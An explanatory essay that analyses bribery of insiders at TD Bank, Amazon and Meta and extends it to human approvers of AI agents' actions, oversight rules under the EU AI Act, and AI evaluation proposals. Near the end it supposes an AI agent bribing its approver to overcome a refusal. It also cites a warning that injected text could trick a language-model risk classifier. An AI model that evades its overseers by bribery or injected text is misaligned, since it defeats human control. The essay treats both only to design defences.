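Wilfredo Aquino, the assistant manager of the Midtown Manhattan branch, processed more of these transactions than anyone else there, according to the IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering* (2026). He issued about 1,680 checks worth over $92 million and accepted more than $11,000 in gift cards, although a colleague had warned that the activity "looks like money laundering." He pleaded guilty in January 2026. In July, a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according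 to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*.

### A price list for accounts and cards

Other launderers used TD Bank to get drug money to Colombia, where they withdrew it from cash machines. Each card had a daily limit, so they needed many cards. Leonardo Ayala, who worked at a branch in Doral, Florida, agreed to charge them $700 to open a business account, $150 to open a personal account, and $50 for each debit card order, according to American Banker's *How a TD Bank teller laundered millions for $50 bribes*.

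In one hour at the drive-through window, Ayala ordered 25 cards for a company whose account was in New Jersey. When the bank restricted cards for suspicious activity, he unblocked them. The reported price list has no entry for unblocking, so the bribe for a card seems to have covered it.

Ayala issued over 150 cards between June and November 2023 and received more than $6,000 in bribes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes, Laundering Millions*. The launderers withdrew about $5.5 million, or roughly $37,000 for each $50 card. In June 2026, a judge sentenced Ayala to 24 months in prison.

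The New Jersey accounts came from Oscar Nunez-Flores, a colleague at a branch there. He registered shell companies, which do no real business, and opened accounts for them at about $500 to $2,500 each. In January 2026, he pleaded guilty to helping launderers move over $26 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Colombian ATM Money Laundering Scheme*. Gerardo Aquino, a former employee in Hollywood, Florida, also pleaded guilty in October 2026. He had taken more than $8,000 to open fraudulent accounts, hand out cards and override restrictions on frozen accounts, according to *Former TD Bank worker pleads guilty to $4.8M money laundering* (Once, 2026). About $4.8 million went to Colombia in that scheme, and the court is due to sentence Aquino in March 2027.

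### The rules that TD Bank had switched off

Bribery was only part of the failure at TD Bank, because its software also had large gaps. From January 2018 to April 2024, the software checked about 8% of the bank's transactions and left $18.3 trillion worth unchecked. In about 2011, the bank had switched off several rules about large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and turn them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. One of those rules would have sent analysts 271 alerts about Sze's business accounts, and Sze is not known to have bribed any analysts.

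Another network moved about $123 million through TD Bank between March 2021 and March 2023 while posing as a wholesaler of gold, diamonds and jewellery. Prosecutors attribute this to gaps in the bank's monitoring and describe no payments to staff. So launderers could move very large sums through the bank without bribing anyone.

Branch employees noticed much that the software missed. One branch manager urged regional managers to act against Sze, and several employees sent internal reports about him and his associates. The bank would not have had these warnings if it had relied on software alone. But the team that handled the reports was short of staff. In August 2020, a manager there approved a procedure for telling branches that they did not have to keep reporting the same customers, and several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity.

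The bank's software did not enforce some of its rules. A business account was supposed to have at most 15 debit cards, but some had more than 50. If the software had blocked a sixteenth card, Ayala could not have sold one. The launderers would have needed more accounts, which he listed at $700 each, and the bank would have had more chances to notice them.

TD Bank and its American parent company pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Penalties from regulators brought the total to about $3 billion.

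### Suspended sellers on Amazon

Amazon suspends outside sellers who break its rules, and they can appeal. Consultants for such sellers paid over $100,000 to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020). In return, the staff directly reinstated products or approved appeals they had helped write. The products included dietary supplements that had drawn safety complaints and electronics that Amazon had flagged as flammable. The reinstated products and sellers earned over $100 million in sales.

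The bribed staff also used their access to suspend the accounts of the bribers' competitors. A seller that had followed every rule could lose its account because a rival had paid to have it suspended, much as a bidder might pay an official to disqualify competitors from an auction.

Removing one insider did not end the bribery scheme at Amazon. Nishad Kunju allegedly took bribes as a seller-support worker in Hyderabad, India, then became a consultant and paid his former colleagues. Another consultant, Hadis Nuhanovic, paid one employee more than $20,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison* reports that Nuhanovic recruited and bribed more employees after Amazon fired a member of the scheme. A judge sentenced him in February 2023.

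### Locked accounts at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had an internal channel called "Oops" (Online Operations). Employees were supposed to use it in limited circumstances to help people they knew regain access to their accounts. In 2020 it handled about 50,270 requests, more than twice as many as three years earlier, according to TheWrap's *Meta Fired More Than 2 Dozen Workers for Taking Over Customer Accounts*. Some contractors working as security guards could also use it.

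According to Dawn (2022) and TheWrap, a Wall Street Journal investigation found that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors in a year for improperly taking over accounts. Hackers had allegedly paid some of them thousands of dollars. These were employment decisions, not convictions, and one woman who lost her job over such payments denied wrongdoing.

A hacker who pays to take over somebody else's account is paying a collusive bribe. People who had lost their own accounts also paid intermediaries who claimed to know employees, because Meta offered few ways to get help. If any of that money reached an employee, it was closer to speed money. The employee may not have known which kind of customer was paying. Better customer service would reduce what honest users pay intermediaries, but hackers would still have a reason to bribe staff.

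### Why the bribes were so small

The bribes were tiny compared with the sums the employees helped move or the sales they made possible. Most of the totals in the table are minimums, so the percentages are approximate. Sze's figures include Wilfredo Aquino's.

| Who took the bribes | Bribes | Money moved, sold or stolen | Bribes as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sze's helpers at TD Bank | $57,000 | $474 million | 0.012% |
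| Wilfredo Aquino | $11,000 | $92 million | 0.012% |
| Amazon staff | $100,000 | $100 million | 0.1% |
| Leonardo Ayala | $6,000 | $5.5 million | 0.11% |
| Gerardo Aquino | $8,000 | $4.8 million | 0.17% |
| Edward Low | $26,700 | $484,572 | 5.5% |

These shares understate how large the bribes were relative to what the payers gained, because a launderer has to pass most of the money on and a seller has to pay for the goods. If Sze earned a 1% commission, he made $4.74 million, and the gift cards cost him 1.2% of that. If the Amazon sellers made a 10% profit on their sales, the bribes cost them 1% of the profit. Edward Low, another TD Bank employee, sold confidential customer information to thieves who used it to steal from accounts. The thieves could keep what they stole, so Low's 5.5% is closer to a share of the actual gain. His work was also riskier because customers would notice missing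 money and complain. Low received a 24-month sentence in July 2026 for this and a similar fraud at a second employer.

Even a bribe of 1% of the gain is low if the employee could have held out for more. The most likely reason the bribes were so small is that the employees were competing approvers, and any one of them could do the job. Ayala could order cards in Florida for an account in New Jersey, so if he had asked for $5,000 a card, the launderers could have looked for another employee at any of over 1,100 branches. As with rival permit offices, this competition pushes the bribe down towards the least that any employee will accept.

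Suppose the lowest bribe that an employee would take for a card varies at random between $0 and $10,000, with every amount equally likely. If n employees can issue the card, the lowest of their prices is on average

$10,000 / (n + 1).

If each employee's minimum bribe is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10,000, the lowest minimum averages $5,000 with one employee, $1,000 with nine, and $100 with 99. The second-lowest of the 99 averages about $200, so the employee with the lowest minimum cannot charge much more than that. Nearly all of the 99 would refuse $100, but a launderer would still get the card for about that price. A low bribe is therefore weak evidence of how honest the typical employee is.

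The example assumes that the launderer can identify the employee who would accept the smallest bribe without asking the others. In practice, anyone who refuses might report the offer, so a briber may pay a willing employee extra to avoid searching for another. Someone who already knows the staff, as Kunju did in Hyderabad, makes the search safer and so helps keep bribes low.

No one has tested this explanation on these cases, and the prices only partly support it. Bribes at TD Bank ranged from $50 to $2,500 per account, which is wider than one would expect if launderers could easily compare employees. Some of the range reflects different services, since a business account was worth more to launderers than a personal one, and Nunez-Flores also registered the companies.

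Employees may also have charged little because they thought they wouldn't be caught. If two years in prison cost Ayala only $80,000 in lost pay, bribes of $6,000 were worth taking only if his chance of being caught was below 7.5%. The bank's systems let him order 25 cards in an hour, which gave him some reason to think the risk was low. But he may have misjudged it, and when many employees can do the same job, the one who most underestimates the risk is likely to be among the cheapest to bribe.

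Finally, some of the bribes bought very little. An employee can charge only for the difference between what a bribed employee and an unbribed one would do. TD Bank was already processing Sze's deposits and telling branches to stop reporting some customers, so he might have moved much of the money without the gift cards. Stricter monitoring would have made an employee's help more valuable to him, so he might have offered larger bribes. It would also have made accepting them riskier, so total bribery could have risen or fallen.

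### Cases that never reach a court

Court records do not show how many employees take bribes. In 2019, a team at TD Bank noticed the withdrawals in Colombia and recommended looking for employees involved. The bank did not identify any of the five employees described in the charging document until the authorities arrested one of them in October 2023. It then helped investigators find the other four. Five known offenders could mean ten in total if half get caught, or 100 if one in 20 does.

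The employees who got caught may also have been less careful than those who didn't. Ayala received lists of names at his work email address, and at least one other employee took bribes directly into an account at TD Bank. More careful employees would have left fewer traces and might have charged more.

Investigators are probably also more likely to notice schemes that move a lot of money, which makes the typical bribe look smaller as a share of the money moved. Suppose every corrupt employee takes $5,000, but some help to move $50,000 and others $5 million. The bribe is 10% of the money in the small schemes and 0.1% in the large ones. If only the large schemes end in court, 0.1% will look typical.

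Accounts opened by the five employees explain only part of the Colombian withdrawals in the bank's own figures. Those accounts sent about $39 million to Colombia in all, but customers withdrew $151.8 million from cash machines there in 2021 alone, over five times as much as in 2018. Some of the rest was surely lawful spending by travellers and families. Some may have been laundering that needed no bribe, or that involved employees nobody has identified.

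A bank could learn more, without waiting for arrests, by checking a random sample of its own overrides, much as engineering colleges repeated a random sample of measurements in Gujarat. Suppose employees unblock 100,000 cards a year, and a separate team reviews 1,000 of them chosen at random. If the team finds five that should have stayed blocked, the best estimate for the year is 500. Some of these would be honest mistakes, so the bank would still have to look for payments or for employees who wrongly unblocked cards unusually often.

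## Mandatory human approval of AI actions

Some of the bribed employees at TD Bank and Amazon could reverse decisions made by software. A company that lets AI systems place orders or move money gives its staff similar power if an employee must approve each action first. No documented case of a bribed approver of AI actions has turned up, but this is weak evidence that approvers are honest, because the job is new and bribes can stay hidden for years. For now, the risk can only be inferred from other kinds of approvers.

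### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, so that people can oversee them in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

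This is less than many people mean by human approval, because the system may act first and the overseer may never step in. A borrower the software rejected might still pay an overseer to override the decision, and one it accepted might pay an overseer who threatens to reverse it. Without such a threat, an applicant who is happy with the software's decision has no reason to pay anyone.

Article 14 requires people to confirm the output in only one case. When software identifies somebody at a distance, for example by their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider a second check disproportionate.

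Requiring two people to confirm a match makes it harder to buy a false match but easier to pay to escape a true one. Suppose each confirmer has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the other. Someone who wants a false match needs both to be corrupt, which has a 1% chance. Someone who wants to escape a true match needs only one of them to refuse, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 19%. With a single confirmer, the chance would be 10% in both cases.

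None of these rules applies yet. After delays in preparing technical standards, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

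### How agent products ask for permission

Many companies already ask for human approval when they use AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with the help of other software. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe checkpoints at which an agent pauses until a person gives permission or more information. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends roughly this procedure:

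1. Fixed rules sort each proposed action by risk. An agent may read data without asking and needs one reviewer for a minor change. It needs stricter approval, sometimes from several reviewers, to spend money, delete data or write to outsiders.
2. The agent pauses, and the reviewer receives the proposed action along with the agent's reasoning, its data and the likely consequences.
3. If the reviewer does not answer in time, the request goes to another reviewer or a manager, or the system blocks the action.
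4. The company records who reviewed the request, when they received it, when they answered and what they decided.

If a reviewer does not answer a request to approve an AI action within the time limit, the action usually does not go ahead, whereas under approval by default an applicant may proceed if the office does not answer. A reviewer could therefore block a supplier's order without ever recording a refusal. Passing unanswered requests to someone else removes most of this power, because the first reviewer can then cause only a short delay.

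AWS also describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a type of action once and the agent may then repeat it without asking. Such an approval can be worth far more to a briber than permission for a single action. If a reviewer lets an agent pay any invoice of up to $5,000 from one supplier, and the supplier sends 200 false ones, a single bribe could bring in $1 million. AWS therefore advises companies to limit each standing approval to a specific command or resource and to make it easy to revoke. Riskier actions should not qualify, or should need fresh confirmation at regular intervals.

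The fixed rules in step 1 matter for a similar reason. AWS warns against letting a language model sort requests if it reads the same material as the agent, because text in that material could trick the model into rating a dangerous request as harmless. A dishonest supplier could then get a request through without bribing a reviewer.

### Employees who approve their employer's AI

A company has no reason to bribe its employee to approve its own agent's work, since it can tell the employee to work faster or change the rules. Bribes would come from outsiders, such as a supplier whose bid the agent ranked second or a customer whose refund it refused.

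The employer is usually the victim of such a deal and so has reason to look for it. A supplier whose invoice a reviewer is holding back can also complain to the employer, who will probably want to keep a good supplier. This makes extortion riskier than at a permit office where nobody above the official cares how long applicants wait. But the employer has less reason to look when the harm falls on others. A bank earns fees on a launderer's transfers until the authorities notice, so it may not try hard to find out why a reviewer keeps approving them.

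The person who approves an AI agent's action is often the one who asked for it, because agents are designed to ask their users for permission (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). Someone who approves their own agent's purchase of a plane ticket has nothing to offer the airline in return for a bribe except their own business. If they were spending their employer's money instead, they could take a kickback from the seller, as buyers could long before AI.

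### Outside professionals whom the applicant pays

A law might instead require a check by somebody outside the company. The company would then normally choose and pay the checker, as factories in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors, so a strict checker could lose customers. Researchers got the Gujarat auditors to report more honestly by changing several things at once, including assigning them to factories at random and paying them from a central pool.

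The EU has adopted part of this approach for whole AI systems, though not for individual actions. Its AI Office mainly supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that belong to very large online platforms. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the July 2026 regulation requires the Commission to give the work to a "notified body", an organisation authorised to carry out such tests. The company that makes the system pays this body directly.

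Direct payment resembles Gujarat's old system, but the power to choose the tester probably matters more. Under the regulation, the Commission entrusts the work to the notified body and can withdraw the work at once if the body does it badly. A tester who wants more work therefore has to satisfy the Commission rather than the company. The tester could still take a bribe, but would no longer have to be lenient to stay in business.

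In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed something similar for developers of the most powerful AI. The Decoder reports that each developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. The proposal also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. But a fee is itself a financial tie, so the evaluator's independence depends largely on who sets the fee and whether the developer can refuse to hire the same evaluator again. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to ensure that evaluators are funded. One way to do this would be a common pool that all developers pay into.

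### A government desk for AI training

A government office that approved AI actions would be the closest match to a permit desk, because an applicant who disliked its decision could not go elsewhere. The main proposals for government approval cover the training and release of the most capable AI models, not the everyday actions of agents.

AI companies disagree about how much power the checker should have. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), OpenAI proposed an evaluator who could not block a model's release, and eight days later Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse releases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he wants the government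 to be able to block training as well. He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) gives more detail. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Other evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do. An agency could stop the training of a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards, a power Parekh compares to a licence to train. Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

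Some parts of this plan would give officials much more opportunity to take bribes than others. Officials have no influence over the waiting period if the law fixes its length and it ends automatically, but if they can shorten it for developers they trust, a developer might pay for an earlier date. Officials would have a lot of discretion in judging whether a model's safeguards match its abilities, because honest experts can disagree about that. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but Amodei prefers to judge abilities and safeguards because this rewards developers for making models safer.

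The sums at stake could also be far larger than at any building department. In a made-up example, a company that expects to earn $5 million a day from a new model loses $150 million if approval takes an extra 30 days. An official with a 50% chance of being caught and losing $2 million should in theory refuse any bribe below $1 million, but the company could easily offer many times that. Higher salaries and fines for officials would therefore do little to prevent bribery unless several people had to agree and publish their reasons. However, rivals and journalists would probably watch these approvals closely, as they do with large mining permits.

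An agency that can stop training halfway can also hold up a company that has already spent most of the money. Approving the plan before training starts would reduce this problem, but some dangers may appear only in the finished product, as with building inspections.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. He argued that testing is a fixed cost, which large AI companies can absorb but the makers of many small, custom models cannot. For example, rules that cost $20 million a year to follow would take 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion a year, and 40% if it earns $50 million. If the rules kept small companies out, the large ones could charge more. The extra income would be a rent like those Tullock described, even if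 no official took a bribe.

The objection is weaker if the rules apply only to the largest developers. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would cover models with dangerous abilities and use revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. If Amodei's later plan used similar thresholds, it would exempt most of the small models that Sacks had in mind. A start-up competing with the leaders would still face the cost once it crossed the threshold. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. Extending the rules to smaller models would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

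### When checking is scarcer than doing

An approver can earn a rent without breaking any law if few people can do the checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will become common as AI work gets cheaper. In their theory, the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling as computers improve and companies gather more data, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less, because people have limited time and often need years of experience to recognise a mistake.

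For example, suppose a firm spends $900 on one lawyer's time to draft a contract and $100 on another's to check it. Checking is then 10% of the total cost. If an AI system drafts the contract for $1, checking is 99% of the total cost, and the number of contracts the firm can safely use depends almost entirely on how many its lawyers can check.

A shortage of checkers raises what they can charge. Suppose 1,000 companies a day each want one check, and the value they place on it ranges evenly from $0 to $1,000. Qualified people can do only 300 checks a day. If checkers sell to the highest bidders, the price settles at $700, since 300 companies are willing to pay at least that. If a checker would do the work for $100 per check, the other $600 is rent, or $180,000 a day for all 300 checks.

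This money is lawful if the checkers charge it openly as a fee, or if they are employees who earn a good salary because few others can do the job. Bribery becomes tempting when the official price is too low. If the rules fix the price at $100 and checkers serve companies in order of arrival, 900 companies will want one of the 300 checks. A company that values a check at $900 would gain $800 by getting one, and might offer a checker part of that gain to be among the 300, in which case the same rent goes to the checker in secret.

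Some of what looks like rent may be payment for risk. Catalini and colleagues expect income to shift towards people and firms that take responsibility when AI work goes wrong. If a checker charges $700 for work that takes $100 worth of time, but has a 1% chance of having to pay $50,000 for a missed mistake, $500 of the fee covers the expected loss and only $100 is rent.

Companies may avoid high fees by not checking at all. Catalini and colleagues regard this as a serious danger, because a company can keep the profit from unchecked work while others bear much of the harm. A law that requires approval prevents this, but it also raises the amount companies will pay for each approval. A company that can skip a check will pay no more than the losses it expects the check to prevent, while one that may not act without approval will pay up to its whole profit from the action.

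High pay normally attracts newcomers, so more people might learn to check AI work and ease the shortage. Catalini and colleagues doubt that enough will, because companies are automating the junior jobs where people used to gain the necessary experience. They also argue that experts help to train their own replacements when they turn their knowledge into data. This replacement reduces both the supply of checkers and the demand for them, so it could raise or lower their pay. The theory gives a good reason to expect checkers to earn rents, but we cannot use it to predict how large those rents will be in any particular trade.

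### What a place in the queue could be worth

In a hypothetical example, one approver receives 300 requests a day from a company's AI agents, and each request waits about five hours. Thirty of the requests concern outsiders, such as suppliers waiting for an order, who would each pay $200 to skip the wait. If the approver charges all 30 the full amount, the bribes come to $6,000 a day.

If getting caught costs the approver $300,000 in fines and lost pay, an approver who cares only about money will stay honest if the daily chance of getting caught is more than

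$6,000 / $300,000 = 2%.

An approver who ran a 2% risk of getting caught each day would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a year of 250 working days. Many real bribe-takers have lasted far longer. If the risk is only 0.1% a day, or about 22% a year, the expected loss is $300 a day, a twentieth of the bribes. The loss from getting caught would then have to be $6 million to deter the approver.

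Colleagues might not notice the queue-jumping either. An approver who handles 300 requests in eight hours spends 96 seconds on each, so moving 30 of them to the front delays the others by at most 48 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table after the first changes one of them:

| Situation | Bribes per approver per day | Daily chance of getting caught needed to deter |
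|---|---|---|
| One approver, five-hour wait | $6,000 | 2% |
| Wait cut to one hour, worth $40 to each payer | $1,200 | 0.4% |
| Requests shared equally among ten approvers | $600 | 0.2% |
| Skipping the wait worth ten times as much | $60,000 | 20% |

The third row assumes that the wait stays at five hours and that each payer depends on one particular approver. Each approver has less to gain than in the first row, but ten people face the temptation instead of one.

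If another approver in this example costs $600 a day, the $6,000 that outsiders would pay in bribes could hire ten more, which would surely end the wait. A company that bears the cost of the delay itself will probably hire them if it can find qualified people. But here the suppliers bear much of that cost, so the company may not notice it until they raise their prices. A government office may know about the queue and still have no budget to shorten it.

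Bribes for approval itself would probably be fewer and larger. If a fraudster offers the same approver $20,000 to let an agent pay one false invoice, the chance of getting caught for that decision must exceed 6.7% to deter the approver. A shorter queue would not reduce this bribe.

### What would make bribery easier or harder

Full records would make the sale of faster approvals fairly easy to spot. If an approver usually takes five hours to answer but repeatedly answers one supplier's requests within minutes, anyone who checks the recorded times will see the pattern. Records are less useful against undeserved approvals, because they show who approved a payment but not whether an honest person would have refused it.

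Random assignment would stop a fraudster from choosing a corrupt approver, but a corrupt approver could still demand money from whoever is waiting. It also depends on the honesty of the people who run the software, as the manipulation of assignments at Madagascar's main port showed.

Interchangeable approvers, like rival permit offices, help against extortion and delay but make undeserved approvals easier to buy. A company can avoid this drawback by having software send each request to a randomly chosen approver, and to another randomly chosen one if the first does not answer. But the software should not send a refused request to someone new just because the applicant asks again.

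Software could also recheck the approvers' decisions, which is probably the biggest advantage of this setting over an ordinary permit office. If a separate team rechecks 1% of approvals at random, an approver who wrongly approves a single request has a 1% chance of exposure. If exposure would cost the approver $300,000, the lowest bribe worth taking is $3,000. If software rechecks every approval and exposes half of the wrongful ones, that bribe rises to $150,000.

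Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because similar systems tend to miss the same mistakes. A request that fooled the agent might also fool the software that rechecks the approval. A company can reduce this problem by testing the software with requests known to be wrong. If the software does well, the company may stop having a person read every request and send people only the ones that look suspicious. It would then have fewer approvals to protect, but they would be the ones where a dishonest applicant has the strongest reason to offer a bribe.

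The speed of AI agents could push bribes up, but what an applicant will pay depends on how much money a delay would lose them. If an agent needs half an hour for a task, a five-hour wait makes the whole job take 11 times as long, while the same wait hardly mattered when a person needed a week. The agent can work on something else while it waits, though, so the delay may cost very little unless a deadline is close or a rival can act first. A supplier whose price offer expires in an hour may lose the whole sale, and an approver who knows this can ask for much more than $200.

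A shortage of qualified approvers has a similar effect, because it lengthens the queue and leaves applicants with fewer alternatives. Strict job requirements can cause such a shortage. For example, a rule that only certified specialists may approve medical actions should improve decisions, but it also gives each specialist more power over the people waiting.

Many approvers may also stop paying close attention to what they approve when an agent keeps sending them requests, a problem Mitchell and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue". Agents produce long records of their reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Part of the evidence comes from programmers' accounts of working with coding agents, so the problem could be smaller where approvers have more time or handle fewer requests. AWS also warns that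 sending every action to a reviewer can cause approval fatigue.

Approving requests without reading them can both reduce bribery and make it harder to detect. If an approver accepts everything, a fraudster has no reason to pay for approval, but the check no longer protects anyone. A bribe can still buy faster approval if requests have to wait for the approver's click. If the approver refuses some requests but approves others unread, a bribed approval is harder to distinguish from a careless one, because an approver who has let through 20 bad requests by mistake can plausibly claim that the twenty-first was a mistake too.

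Asking for approval only when the stakes are high, as AWS recommends, gives approvers time to read each request, but it also means each remaining approval is worth more to a dishonest applicant. If a company cuts its requests from 300 to 30 a day, reviewers could recheck every decision and still do less work than when they approved all 300. This would probably be a better use of the time saved than cutting staff.

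An AI agent with a budget might itself pay an approver if it had learned to treat a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task. Mitchell and colleagues list unauthorised financial transactions among the risks of agents, but this is not evidence of bribery, and there is no known case of an agent bribing its approver. A company could guard against it by blocking payments from agents to the people who review their work.
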